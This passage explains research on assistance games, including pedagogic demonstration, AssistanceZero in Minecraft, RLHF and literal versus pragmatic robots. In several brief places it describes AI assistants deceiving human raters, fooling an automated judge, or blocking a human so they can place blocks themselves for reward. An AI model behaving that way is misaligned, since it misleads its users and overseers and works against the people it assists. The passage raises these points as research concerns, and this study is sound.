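| What happens | Average total reward (calculated) |
|---|---|
| The robot learns nothing | 51.5 |
| Expert demonstration, IRL robot | 69 |
| Pedagogic demonstration, IRL robot | about 69.272 |
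| The robot knows θ from the start | about 69.278 |

The larger of θ and 1 − θ averages 3/4. An expert makes two of whichever item she values more, worth 2 × 3/4, or 1.5. A robot that learns nothing keeps its original mean of 0.5 and makes 50 of each item, worth 50, for a total of 51.5. An expert and an IRL robot together make 92 of the more valuable item, worth 92 × 3/4, or 69.

With teaching, the total is 51 when θ is in the middle range, which has a width of 10/92. Outside that range the players make 92 of the better item, as before. The average is

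51 × 10/92 + 92 × (1 − (51/92)²) ≈ 5.543 + 63.728 ≈ 69.272

where the second term adds up the values of θ on both sides of the middle range. If the robot knew θ, the human could simply act as an expert and earn 1.5. The robot would make 50 of each when θ is between 4/9 and 5/9, and 90 of the better item otherwise, which averages 50 × 1/9 + 90 × (1 − (5/9)²), or about 67.778. The total would then be about 69.278.

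Watching an expert therefore adds 17.5 to the total, and teaching adds only another 0.27, or about 0.4%. In this game the expert assumption lowers the total very little on average. The gap in Russell's example is larger, $51.00 against $46.92, because his θ is close to 0.5, where teaching gains the most. Teaching changes what the human does for only about 11% of the possible values of θ, and the average gain for those values is only 2.5.

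The gain is small partly because even a robot that knew θ would add only 0.278 to what the expert and the IRL robot achieve. Teaching captures about 98% of that, and almost all of the rest is the reward that the human gives up by making one of each. So the office game shows that expert demonstration can be suboptimal, but it would be a poor argument for redesigning a robot.

In this game, only the human has to change her behaviour to get the benefit of teaching, because the robot does not have to know that she is teaching. If she makes one of each, a literal robot, which treats her behaviour as expert demonstration, infers that θ is exactly 0.5. A pragmatic robot, which assumes she chose her behaviour to teach, infers that θ is between 41/92 and 51/92. The mean is 0.5 in both cases, so both robots make 50 of each.

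Another referee asked whether the example works only because the human and the robot have different abilities. In this game it does. If the human could also make 90 of one item or 50 of each, an expert would make 50 of each whenever θ was between 4/9 and 5/9, exactly when the robot should too. The robot could copy her and always be right, so she would gain nothing by teaching. The original human needs to teach because she makes so few items that her own best choice almost never shows that she would like the robot to make a mixture.

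### A simulated teacher on a grid

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching in a larger problem, in which the human and the robot have the same abilities but face different situations. In the first half of the game, the human steers the robot from the middle of a grid while the robot observes. In the second half, the robot starts from a random square and steers itself. The reward is a weighted sum of 3 or 10 features, each measuring closeness to a point on the grid. The robot knows where these points are but not their weights, which lie between −1 and 1, so it doesn't know which points to approach and which to avoid.

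In one example the grid has two areas of high reward. An expert goes straight to the better one and stays there, which teaches the robot where the maximum is but little else. A pedagogic demonstration passes through both areas, and the robot infers the reward much more accurately.

No people took part in the experiment. A program played the human, and the robot used Ziebart and colleagues' maximum-entropy IRL. Finding the human's exact best response would have taken too much computation, so the program used an approximation. It first calculated φ_θ, the feature totals that the robot would expect to see on average from a person with the true θ. Then it chose the path τ that maximised

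φ(τ) · θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

Here φ(τ) lists the feature totals along the path. The first term is the reward the human collects, and the second is a penalty for any mismatch between these totals and those the robot expects from someone with her reward. The number η sets how much communication matters compared with reward. Since the robot expects people to vary their paths, its expected totals are an average over many paths, some of which visit the second-best area. A single path can match that average only by visiting several places.

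The researchers drew 500 sets of reward weights at random for each number of features and ran both kinds of demonstration on each set. Their main measure was regret, the value that the robot loses by acting on the reward it inferred instead of the true one. They also compared the behaviour that the two rewards predict, using a standard measure called KL divergence, and the distance between the two rewards themselves. Hadfield-Menell gives the averages in his thesis, and lower numbers are better:

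| | Expert, 3 features | Pedagogic, 3 features | Expert, 10 features | Pedagogic, 10 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regret | 11.3 | 0.2 | 16.1 | 4.3 |
| Difference in predicted behaviour | 5.53 | 0.1 | 6.2 | 2.4 |
| Distance between rewards | 9.7 | 1.0 | 15.3 | 13.3 |

Teaching did better on every measure. The F statistic, which compares the variation a factor explains with the variation left over, was above 962 each time (p < .0001), so chance is not a plausible explanation. The benefit was far larger than in the office. With three features, teaching eliminated about 98% of the regret.

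With ten features it eliminated almost three quarters of the regret, although the inferred reward was hardly any closer to the true one. The teacher helped the robot choose good paths without conveying much more of what she valued. As with Abbeel and Ng's simulated car, a robot can behave well with a reward that is quite wrong. The errors might matter if the robot later had to act in a setting where they changed which actions seemed best.

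A referee wondered whether the result came from giving the robot only one demonstration, and the experiment can't rule this out. An expert who started from many different squares would sometimes go to the second-best area because it was closer, and the robot would then learn about that area without any teaching. The advantage of teaching might therefore shrink as the robot sees more expert demonstrations. The experiment shows that teaching helps a great deal when the robot sees one path from one starting point.

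### Why it helps to expect mistakes

In a follow-up experiment, the researchers varied how rational the robot assumed the human to be, a setting that works like β in the noisily rational model. The teaching program adapted to each setting, and regret was lowest at intermediate values.

Many rewards have the same optimal path, so a robot that expects perfect behaviour can't tell which of them the human has. In the pan example, it can't tell a dislike of 3 units from one of 300. A robot that expects occasional slips can, because someone with the stronger dislike would slip less often. Allowing for mistakes therefore lets the robot learn more from behaviour, but only up to a point, since a robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from what it sees.

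The robot assumed that the simulated human made random mistakes. The assumption was false but still useful, because the human knew about it and could choose a path that the robot would interpret correctly.

A real teacher would have to do something similar in her head, thinking about how the robot learns as well as about the task. The survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) notes that for complicated robots, people may find it easier to give a nearly optimal demonstration than to teach optimally. The grid experiment avoids this difficulty by giving the human a program that already contains a model of the robot's learning method. It therefore measures what a very well-informed teacher could achieve. Tests with real people came later.

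### Two players that nobody can program together

The paper's optimal pair of policies is the best that the human and the robot could do if they coordinated perfectly before the human learned θ. Real players might settle on a worse pair or fail to settle on any, and the paper does not claim to have solved the game in practice.

The office game has an example of each. Suppose the human makes two paperclips when she wants staples and two staples when she wants paperclips, and the robot reads her choices that way. Neither player can do better by changing policy alone, since a human who made what she wanted would get 90 of the wrong item from the robot. The pair is therefore an equilibrium, meaning each policy is a best response to the other. Calculated as before, it earns about 68.28 on average, roughly 1 less than the natural arrangement. Hadfield-Menell proves in his thesis, with a different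 example, that an equilibrium in an assistance game need not be the best available pair.

A mismatch is much worse. If the human teaches in the natural way and the robot expects the reversed code, the average total falls to about 24.8, less than half of what a robot would earn by ignoring her completely.

Hadfield-Menell told Filan that equilibria in these games should be interpreted carefully, and that their main use is to reveal limits. If even the best pair of policies leaves the robot ignorant of something the human cares about, the two need more interaction before anyone deploys the robot. He trusts equilibria less as predictions of how people behave, although he sees some truth in them. For example, some people avoid clicking on a video because they know the recommender system will show them more like it, and he gives his own robots better demonstrations because he knows what mistakes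 they are likely to make.

He also described a trade-off between how much a human can communicate and how badly things can go wrong. Suppose a person steers through a practice maze whose squares mean nothing to her. She could use her moves as a binary code to spell out her preferences in any detail she liked. But many codes are possible, and if the robot uses a different one, nothing limits how badly it might behave. She would have swapped the problem of specifying her preferences for what he called a "preference specification specification problem". A person who simply solves the maze as well as she can tells the robot less. But the robot only has to assume that people tend to do what they want, and her small mistakes will usually mislead it only a little.

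The reduction to a POMDP avoids all of this by letting one coordinator write both policies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note in their conclusion that this assumes someone can program both actors to follow an agreed policy, which they call "clearly infeasible in reality". They thought the calculation might still help train people to be better teachers, and they left open how two independent actors would reach policies that are best responses to each other. A designer can program the robot to follow its policy from the best pair, but can influence the human's policy only indirectly.

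## The view that helping needs interaction but no second player

A designer who can program the robot but not the human could plan for the robot alone and treat the human as part of its environment. Her behaviour still depends on what she wants, and the robot still works alongside her, watches her and asks her questions. But the robot is the only decision-maker in the model, so the designer doesn't have to explain how two independent players would settle on a good pair of policies.

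### Helping someone whose goal is hidden

*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) models help as a series of episodes. At the start of each episode, a person picks a goal from a finite list, such as the dishes she might cook. The assistant can see the state of the world and everything she does, but not her goal. They take turns, and the assistant may do nothing on its turn. All rewards are defined from the person's point of view, so if she wants coffee, the assistant is rewarded when she gets it, not when it gets coffee itself. Fern and colleagues compare the assistant to a secretary, who is expected to learn the boss's habits in order to help, not to replace the boss.

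The model, called a hidden-goal MDP, has much the same ingredients as an assistance game, plus the person's policy for each state and goal, which an assistance game leaves open. The policy doesn't have to be good, but the designer fixes it before the assistant starts to plan. The goal is then the only unknown, so the assistant faces a POMDP.

To estimate the person's policy, Fern and colleagues start with the noisily rational model and weight it as if it came from a certain number of observations. Each action the person takes then shifts the estimate towards her own habits. If two routes are equally short and she always takes the left one, the assistant comes to expect her to go left.

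The problem is hard even when the person's policy is fixed and the world has no chance events. It is then PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. But the person in the proof acts at random and reveals nothing about her goal until it is too late to help. Fern and colleagues consider such cases very different from the ones a real assistant is likely to meet.

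When the person accepts any help that suits her goal and loses nothing by ignoring the rest, the assistant can do well without planning ahead or asking questions. It offers the help most likely to suit her, given the goals that are still possible. If she ignores the offer and does something else, the goals that fit her choice had at most half of the probability, because otherwise the assistant would have offered help with that choice instead. Each wrong offer therefore rules out goals that held at least half of the remaining probability. With eight equally likely recipes, the assistant can make at most three wrong offers before only one recipe is left.

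Twelve computer science students tried assistants of this kind in two small computer games. In one, they crossed a grid of 49 squares to fetch an item such as wood, food or gold. They had to open a door at every step, and the assistant tried to open the right one for them. Compared with the fewest actions an unaided player would need, the assistant saved 51% or 55%, depending on how it planned. Opening doors at random would have saved 25%, and an assistant that knew the goal would have saved 78%. In the other game, the students cooked one of eight recipes, and the savings were 54% and 64%. The tasks were tiny and had few possible goals, but the assistants helped real people a lot while treating them as part of the environment.

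### What a fixed human leaves out

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues regard the hidden-goal MDP as a special case of their game, in which θ specifies a goal, but they object that the human in that MDP has no incentive to teach. Fern and colleagues had said much the same about their own model, which assumes that the person is "oblivious to the presence and beliefs of the assistant". They thought it would be interesting to drop this assumption if the problem stayed manageable.

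The objection is limited because the fixed policy can be any policy. A designer who has seen Harriet open the cupboard and point at the spare beans can include pointing in Harriet's policy, and the robot will then interpret it correctly. In the office game, a robot whose designer gives it the pedagogic human as a fixed policy does just as well as the robot in the best pair, because the robot's policy in that pair is a best response to the human's. So once the designer knows how the human behaves, a second player isn't needed to work out what the robot should do.

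A fixed policy can't explain why Harriet points, or predict that she will stop once the robot has found the beans. In the 2016 game, her best action depends on what the robot believes, while in a hidden-goal MDP it depends only on the state of the world and her goal. The policy may also become outdated, since Harriet may start to rely on the robot and behave differently if the designer improves it. In the door-opening study, some players took the same path whatever the assistant did, and others adapted to it.

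### One policy that learns and acts

Rohin Shah, a research scientist at DeepMind, and his co-authors defended the single-agent approach in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020). Shah explained on TalkRL, a reinforcement learning podcast, that once the human's policy is fixed, an assistance game becomes a POMDP in which θ is a hidden part of the state. The human's behaviour becomes part of the transition function because it depends on θ and determines what happens next.

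The 2016 reduction instead used a coordinator that plans for both players. When the cook's policy is fixed, the planner in the two-recipe example chooses among the robot's four options rather than 64. The resulting plan is the best one for that cook but may be poor for anyone else.

The paper was mainly an argument against reward learning. A reward learner has separate modules for estimating the human's reward and acting on the estimate. Shah and his co-authors proved that this is equivalent to a two-phase assistance problem in which all communication comes before any action. An assistant without that division can do everything a reward learner can, as well as some things a reward learner can't.

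Shah's main example is a robot that has to bake a pie for Alice while she is at the office. It doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry, and it can't reach her to ask. The crust is the same for all three, so the robot can make it, wait for Alice to come home, ask her about the filling and then finish the pie. A reward learner can't form this plan, because its acting module can't ask questions and its learning module can't bake.

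We can calculate what the plan is worth with some invented numbers. Alice comes home at five. The crust takes an hour to make, and filling and baking the pie takes another. There is only one pie tin. Alice values the right pie at 10 and a wrong one at 2. Each hour she waits after five subtracts 1, and answering a question subtracts 0.5. The robot considers the three fillings equally likely.

| Plan | Pie ready | Value to Alice |
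|---|---|---|
| Guess the filling and bake before she is home | 5:00 | 10 × 1/3 + 2 × 2/3 = 4.67 |
| Ask at five, then make the whole pie | 7:00 | 10 − 0.5 − 2 = 7.5 |
| Make the crust, ask at five, then fill and bake | 6:00 | 10 − 0.5 − 1 = 8.5 |

The robot that starts on the crust before asking gains an hour, because it will need the crust whichever pie Alice wants. Suppose the robot has learned that Alice wants apple with probability p. Baking an apple pie without asking is worth 10p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 8p. This exceeds 8.5, the value of making the crust first and then asking, when p is above about 0.81, so a robot that is 90% sure should have the apple pie ready at five without asking. At p = 0.75, guessing is worth 8, which is better than asking and then making the whole pie but worse than making the crust first and then asking. At that probability, asking is therefore worthwhile only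 if the robot has already made the crust.

If there are only apples in the house, Alice's answer can't change what the robot bakes. Asking would lower her reward by 0.5 and gain nothing, so the robot doesn't ask. A module whose only job is to learn θ has no such reason not to ask. Shah imagines a new household robot that sensibly asks Alice when she likes to have dinner, then asks what colour she would paint her house and where she would want to hide if aliens arrived from Mars. All of these questions are about her preferences. A robot that plans and learns together can predict that Martians are unlikely to arrive, and put off that question until they do.

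The third benefit comes from watching people in the middle of a task. If Alice starts collecting ingredients for a pie, a robot that is loading the dishwasher can infer what she is doing and fetch the mixing bowl. In standard IRL, the robot would first observe a complete demonstration and then help on a later occasion.

A designer might try to keep the two modules by alternating between them, with ten steps of learning, then ten of acting. Shah and his co-authors considered this common suggestion and concluded that it does not work. In the pie example, the acting module would still plan as if nobody would ever tell it the filling. In its first ten steps, it might make only the crust, or it might also put in the cherries.

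A programmer could write a special rule for pies, but a single plan makes that unnecessary. However, the robot in all these examples plans perfectly. Shah told TalkRL that the paper is only about whether the ideal assistant is the one people want, not how to build it. The ideal assistant would keep a probability for every reward Alice might have and update all of them whenever she acted, which takes far too much computation in any realistic problem.

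### Building houses in Minecraft

For years, researchers solved only very small assistance games. In *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* (2019), Woodward, Finn and Hausman trained two networks together, a principal and an assistant, in episodes of ten steps. Only the principal received information on which type of object to collect. The assistant learned to help, and when movement carried a penalty, it earned more of the reward than the principal did.

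Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, increased the number of possible goals from fewer than 20 to more than 10⁴⁰⁰. In their game, a human and an assistant build a house in a simplified version of the video game Minecraft, and only the human can see the plan. The site measures 11 by 10 by 10 blocks. Each position can hold one of ten types of block, counting air, and each player has over 20,000 possible actions. Both players receive a reward of 1 when placing or breaking a block brings the building closer to the plan, and −1 when it takes the building further from it. The plans came from houses that people had built for an earlier dataset, and the researchers set some aside for testing.

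They first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, and it failed. The assistant's early attempts to place blocks were usually wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. It improved slightly when they gave it extra training in choosing the correct blocks and rewarded it only for its own actions. But they warn that rewarding an assistant only for its own actions could be dangerous, since it could earn more by stopping the human from building so that it can place the blocks itself. The reward would then depend on who is acting, which was also the problem with the robot that wanted coffee.

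AssistanceZero instead separates prediction from action. It is based on AlphaZero, the chess program from the earlier discussion of final and instrumental value, which chooses moves by simulating many possible continuations. AlphaZero can do this because it knows the rules and what counts as winning. The Minecraft assistant doesn't know what the human will do next or which blocks are right, so a neural network has to predict both. The network takes in everything that has happened so far and has four outputs:

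- a probability for each action the assistant might take;
- an estimate of the total reward still to come;
- a prediction of the human's next action;
- the probability of each type of block at every position in the finished house.

In each simulation, the program tries an action for the assistant, draws a human action from the prediction, and scores the result with the block probabilities. If the network gives a position a 0.8 probability of being wood, placing wood there is worth 0.8 − 0.2, or 0.6, on average. If the probability is 0.4, the average is −0.2, and the assistant does better to wait for more evidence. After many simulations, the assistant takes an action that the search favoured. Training then adjusts the network to match the search's choices, the rewards that followed, the human's actions and the real plan.

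The block probabilities are a rough substitute for a belief about whole houses. They can't represent, for example, that the walls are either all stone or all wood. But if the human lays one stone, the network can raise the probability of stone in every wall.

### Finding a human to practise with

The method depends heavily on the quality of its simulated human. One option is to train the human and the assistant together, as Woodward and colleagues did. Shah explained on TalkRL why this can go wrong. When a program plays chess against itself, each side learns to exploit any weakness in the other, so the program becomes hard to beat. But two programs that cooperate only have to suit each other, so they can earn the highest possible reward in every practice game and still play badly with a person. This is a practical reason to take the human's policy from data, even for someone who thinks helping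 involves two players.

Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people in 18 building sessions, half alone and half with an experienced player helping, and compared eight models of the human. Two maximised reward, and one of these was close to the noisily rational human. These two models completed 96% and 97% of a house in five minutes, compared with 42% for real people, and predicted people's actions poorly. Models that imitated the recordings predicted much better but built too slowly. The researchers chose a model that combined imitation with planning, which completed 44% in five minutes. Assistants trained with the reward-maximising models performed worst.

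Half of the recordings show people who knew they had help, so the model can learn how people respond to an assistant without a theory of why they respond that way. Formally, though, the model's actions depend only on the state and the goal. To justify this, Laidlaw and colleagues cite the 2016 paper as showing that some optimal human policy has this form. The 2016 result is weaker, because it allows the human's actions to depend on the robot's belief as well. In practice, Laidlaw and colleagues found that a model with a memory of past actions predicted people better than one without.

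The table gives the main results with simulated humans, on houses that the assistants had not seen in training.

| Simulated human | Assistant | House completed | Human's actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Imitation only | Best PPO version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| Imitation only | AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| Imitation and planning | None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
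| Imitation and planning | Fine-tuned imitator | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| Imitation and planning | AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

With AssistanceZero, the simulated human does about a fifth less work in the first test and about a quarter less in the second, and more of the house gets built.

The researchers used the fine-tuned imitator to represent the way companies train chatbots. It first learned to predict a human builder from 10,000 simulated sessions, then to copy the expert helper from the recordings. It barely helped, but only nine recorded sessions had a helper to copy, while AssistanceZero could practise at length with a simulated human and a score based on the true plan. Some of the gap must come from this practice, but the experiment doesn't show how much.

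The researchers did not test a full version of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a system's responses and training favours the kind they prefer. They argue that RLHF would be hard to apply here because more than half of an assistant's actions are movements, and people can't easily judge whether a step left was better than a step up. Their argument is reasonable, but the study omits the comparison that matters most to developers.

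### Sixteen people and a blueprint

Real people also found AssistanceZero useful. Each of 16 participants built the same house five times, once for practice and then, in random order, alone, with the fine-tuned imitator, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert. Nobody told them which assistant was which. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone (p < 0.05). On average, they rated its helpfulness 3.1 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the human expert.

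Participants particularly liked how the assistant learned from corrections. If it had built the walls too high and the human broke one of the extra blocks, it would break the rest. A two-stage reward learner that had finished its learning phase would not have learned from that correction.

So planning with a vast number of possible goals is feasible, and the benefits that Shah described can appear in a working system. Still, all the goals were houses, and the participants could see exactly what they were meant to build. During training, the computer could also check every block against the plan, but few people who ask for help with their work have a plan that a computer could check.

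### The case for staying with reward learning

Few people used assistance games in the years after 2016. By 2022, AI developers had settled on RLHF, a form of reward learning in which no human acts alongside the system and the system keeps no explicit record of its uncertainty about what the user wants. Assistance games were too hard to apply to large models. Laidlaw and colleagues acknowledge that researchers had largely dismissed the games for complex problems because the games require planning under uncertainty about the reward and an accurate model of the human. RLHF requires neither, which is a good reason to choose it.

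Shah had also stopped working on the mathematics. He told TalkRL that plenty of work remained, such as finding algorithms for the ideal assistant, but that it seemed less valuable than other things he could do. Since then, *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, has given the first provably efficient learning algorithms for a human and an assistant who interact repeatedly. It measures success against the best pair of policies in hindsight, one for the human and one for the assistant, and so returns to a two-player model.

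Critics of RLHF say that it gives systems the wrong incentives, and Laidlaw and colleagues mention two problems. People can be fooled into approving of unhelpful responses, so RLHF rewards deception. And because people usually rate one response at a time, a system has little incentive to ask a clarifying question that would only help later. An assistance game avoids both problems in theory, because the reward depends on what the human really wants and on the whole interaction.

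A supporter of RLHF can reply that this confuses how developers train a system with what the trained system does, a distinction Shah draws on TalkRL. Learning from human feedback is a way to train a system, while assistance and two-stage reward learning are ways for it to behave. Human feedback can produce either kind of behaviour. If the people who rate responses prefer a question to a bad guess, a language model can learn to ask when a request is ambiguous, and nobody has to write down an assistance game.

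The distinction is also a problem for supporters of assistance games. In a hand-written planning program, the belief about θ and the rule for acting on it are parts of the code. Deep learning searches for a network that scores well on the training examples, and many different networks do. One might track what the user could want and narrow it down as the conversation goes on. Another might have learned habits that happen to earn the same score, and might act quite differently in an unfamiliar situation. Developers can choose the game they train a network to play, but they don't know how to specify the reasoning it will use.

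AssistanceZero explicitly predicts the house and uses this prediction in a search for actions. Without the search, the trained network chose actions directly and did just as well, with 158 human actions and 27.3% of the house built by the assistant. The network had learned to reproduce the results of the search. It behaves like a good assistant, but nothing in the design guarantees that it still chooses blocks by weighing up possible houses.

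This means that, for current AI systems, an assistance game works better as a description of the behaviour to aim for than as a design for the system itself. RLHF is no safer, since its networks are equally opaque. Shah still holds that AI systems should combine learning about people with acting for them, rather than first work out human values and then optimise them.

### An assistance game for language models

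Laidlaw and colleagues propose using the game as a training environment for language models. The human and the assistant would take turns sending messages until the human ended the conversation. The hidden θ would be a written task description, drawn from a large collection of things people might want done. A second language model, perhaps trained further on real conversations, would play the human. At the end, a third would read the task description and judge whether the assistant had completed the task. For programming, θ could be a set of tests that the finished code must pass.

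Because the score would depend on the whole conversation, the assistant could gain by asking a question early. It would also gain less by deceiving the user. If some tests were hidden from the user, faulty code would still fail them even if the assistant had persuaded the user that the code was fine, so the assistant would have a reason to look for bugs the user had missed.

This works well as long as the judge is reliable. Tests can settle whether a program runs correctly, but for a task such as planning a holiday, the judge would be a language model with a written description. With enough training, an assistant might learn to fool that judge instead of the human. The simulated human is another weak point. The choice of human model made a large difference in the Minecraft experiments, and a language model that states its wishes more clearly than people do would train an assistant to expect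 the same clarity from people.

Another line of research avoids inferring what people want. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), Vivek Myers and colleagues train an assistant to increase the human's influence over what happens, which they call empowerment. Their method outperformed earlier ones of this kind on simple benchmarks and also worked in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, a paper by several of the same researchers listed in the field overview *Assistance games, assistive agents*, extends the idea to language models. An assistant of this kind needs no list of possible goals. In Alice's kitchen, it would have a reason to make the crust, because she could then go on to make any of the three pies. But unless it also learned which pie she wanted, it would have to leave the filling to her.

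## Whether people teach, and whether a robot should assume that they do

Every assistant described so far depends on a human model, whether its designer treats the human as a second player or as part of the environment. Harriet may open the cupboard because she needs beans, as a literal robot assumes, or because she is teaching the robot by letting it see them, as a pragmatic robot assumes. Which assumption works better depends on how people behave when someone is learning from them.

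### Doing a task and showing it

Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, ran two experiments on whether people teach, each with 60 people recruited online. In one, participants moved across a grid to one of three marked squares. Half earned a bonus for reaching the right square. The other half earned a bonus that depended on whether a partner, who would see their moves, could then find the right square. Reaching the square was enough to identify it, but the second group still chose routes that revealed their goal early. They took the more revealing route an average of 1.82 times out of 3, compared with 1.05 for the first group (p < .001).

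The other experiment was closer to an assistance game, because some participants could gain by teaching. The grid contained orange, purple and cyan tiles, and each colour was either safe (0 points) or dangerous (−2 points), which makes eight possible reward functions. Participants knew which colours were safe. Those in the "doing" group collected points on their way to a goal. Those in the "showing" group did the same, but they knew that another person would watch their moves and then cross a different grid, and that they would receive that person's points as a bonus.

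The doing group took efficient routes. The showing group wandered across several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when plain white ones were available, and looped back and forth where two safe colours met. They revisited tiles 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for the doing group. The two groups won about the same number of points, because players did not lose points for extra steps on safe tiles. People might teach less when it takes effort.

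Ho and colleagues explain this behaviour with a simple model. The teacher imagines an observer who assumes expert demonstration, and favours the demonstrations that would lead this observer to the right reward. They compare this to teaching someone what an even number is. The numbers 2, 2, 2 are all even, but 2, 18, 202 make a better lesson, because a learner who sees only 2s might think "even" just means 2.

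A standard IRL program also learned the colours better from the showing group, even though it assumed it was watching experts. So a literal robot can benefit from teaching it does not expect. The teacher in the 2016 grid simulation was a program, but here ordinary people taught without instructions on how to teach.

Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018), in *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, showed these recordings to new participants and asked them which colours were safe. They told some viewers that the demonstrator knew someone was watching and was trying to show them the colours. Recordings from the showing group raised the odds of a correct answer by a factor of about 1.5. The hint about teaching had a much smaller effect, raising the odds by a factor of 1.14 (p < .05), and it seemed to help whether or not the demonstrator had really been teaching. The hint may have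 helped partly by making viewers pay closer attention.

### A robot that expects lessons

People interpret each other pragmatically all the time. *Communication in Action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a friend who says, "I ate some of the pizza in the refrigerator." The statement would still be literally true if the friend had eaten all of it, but a listener will expect to find some left, because the friend could have said "all" and didn't.

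Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, designed a robot that reasons about actions in this way. The difficulty is that the human's best action depends on how the robot will interpret it, while the right interpretation depends on which actions she would choose. Each could go on forever reasoning about what the other believes. Fisac and colleagues avoid this by looking for a fixed point, which is a rule for choosing actions and a rule for interpreting them that fit each other. They assume that the human is noisily rational:

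P(action | θ, belief) ∝ exp(β × Q(action, θ, belief))

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The formula is the one from the pan example, except that Q is the total reward the human and robot can expect *together* after the action. Q includes the effect of the action on the robot's belief, so an action that would mislead the robot has a low Q, and the human will rarely choose it. The robot uses the same formula in Bayes' rule to interpret what she does. A program can calculate both the human's rule for choosing actions and the robot's rule for interpreting them by working backwards from the end of the task.

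In their example, Harriet wants soup, but the robot believes that she wants salad. Both dishes need chopped tomatoes and toasted bread, but only salad needs spinach. Only the robot can toast the bread or purée the tomatoes for the soup. Harriet does nothing on her second turn. A literal robot fails to work out from this that she wants soup. Given the same actions, a pragmatic robot reasons that she would have added spinach if she had wanted salad, so it makes soup.

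Fisac and colleagues also calculated how often the pair would cook the right dish when there are four recipes and the robot starts with no idea which one Harriet wants.

| Reliability of the human | Expert human, literal robot | Teaching human, pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfect | 71% | 100% |

The gains are large unless the human is very unreliable. But the two columns differ in both the human and the robot, so the table doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the robot's interpretation and how much comes from better teaching.

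### Larger games and mismatched pairs

Answering that required a faster way to solve assistance games. In the 2016 reduction, a coordinator had to consider every rule that assigns a human action to each possible θ. Malik and colleagues noticed that the planner can skip most of these rules. Once it has a complete candidate plan for the robot, including the robot's response to each human action, it can calculate which action would earn the human the most reward for each θ. The human knows θ, so she can do the same calculation and choose that action. These best actions form a single rule, and the planner can ignore the others. In the six-recipe example, this leaves 4 choices at each step instead of 16,384.

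With three recipes, the new method reduced the time to find an exact solution from 395 seconds to 0.11 seconds. With four or more, the old method ran out of memory, while the new one solved a game with six recipes in 0.31 seconds. The new method also allows for human mistakes, as long as the human's choices depend on how much each action is worth.

The solutions include some subtle teaching. In the sandwich-or-soup game, a human who wants soup starts with tomatoes, but one who wants a sandwich does nothing on her first turn. Preparing bread would be useful, but soup needs bread too, so the robot might misread her goal. If she waits, the robot can infer that she didn't want to start on the tomatoes.

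Malik and colleagues then paired each kind of simulated human with each kind of robot. The table gives the pairs' success rates with four recipes, when the humans make mistakes and the robots expect them to.

| | Pragmatic robot | Literal robot |
|---|---|---|
| Human teaches | 96.9% | 75.2% |
| Human does not teach | 40.9% | 48.4% |

Both robots do much better with a teacher, and which robot is used matters less than how the human behaves. A literal robot that expected no mistakes succeeded 97.2% of the time with the same imperfect teacher, as often as the pragmatic robot. So some of the literal robot's disadvantage in the table comes from its assumptions about mistakes.

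Malik and colleagues also ran a pilot study in which 12 people cooked with both robots on a computer. The researchers described the pragmatic robot to them as a "student" that expected lessons, and the other as an "observer" that would learn by watching them do the task as well as they could. With five recipes, people succeeded significantly more often with the pragmatic robot. With two to four recipes, the robots did about equally well. Ten of the 12 people preferred the pragmatic robot.

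Many participants said they behaved much the same way with both robots. One explained she always picked ingredients that would rule out the wrong recipes as quickly as possible. This suggests that people may teach even a robot that doesn't expect it, which would favour a pragmatic design. But ten of the participants had technical backgrounds, each game lasted only two steps, and the researchers had explained how each robot learned.

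### The case for a literal robot

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked whether it is safer to assume that people teach or that they don't, when a robot's designer doesn't know which is true. They describe a robot that learns from a demonstration whether it may walk on the grass. Walking on the pavement is always allowed. If the grass is allowed too, a person who isn't teaching is equally likely to use either, while a teacher always uses the grass to show the robot that it's allowed.

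Suppose the robot starts with even odds that walking on the grass is allowed, then sees someone walk on the pavement. A literal robot lowers the probability to 1/3. A pragmatic robot lowers it to 0, because a teacher would have walked on the grass if it were allowed. If the person wasn't teaching and chose the pavement arbitrarily, the pragmatic robot's conclusion is far too strong.

Milli and Dragan proved a general result about such mistakes. Let U(H, R) be the reward that a human H and a robot R earn together. H₀ is a human who doesn't teach, and R₀ is the literal robot, which is the best response to H₀. H₁ is a human who teaches the literal robot, and who does at least as well with it as H₀ does. R₁ is the pragmatic robot, which is the best response to H₁. The proof has three lines:

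- U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀), because R₁ is the best response to H₁.
- U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀), because H₁ does at least as well as H₀ with the literal robot.
- U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁), because R₀ is the best response to H₀.

It follows that U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁), meaning that a literal robot with a teacher does at least as well as a pragmatic robot with someone who isn't teaching. This holds in every game where both players receive the same reward, even if the teacher teaches imperfectly. The percentages from the cooking game follow the same order: 96.9, 75.2, 48.4 and 40.9.

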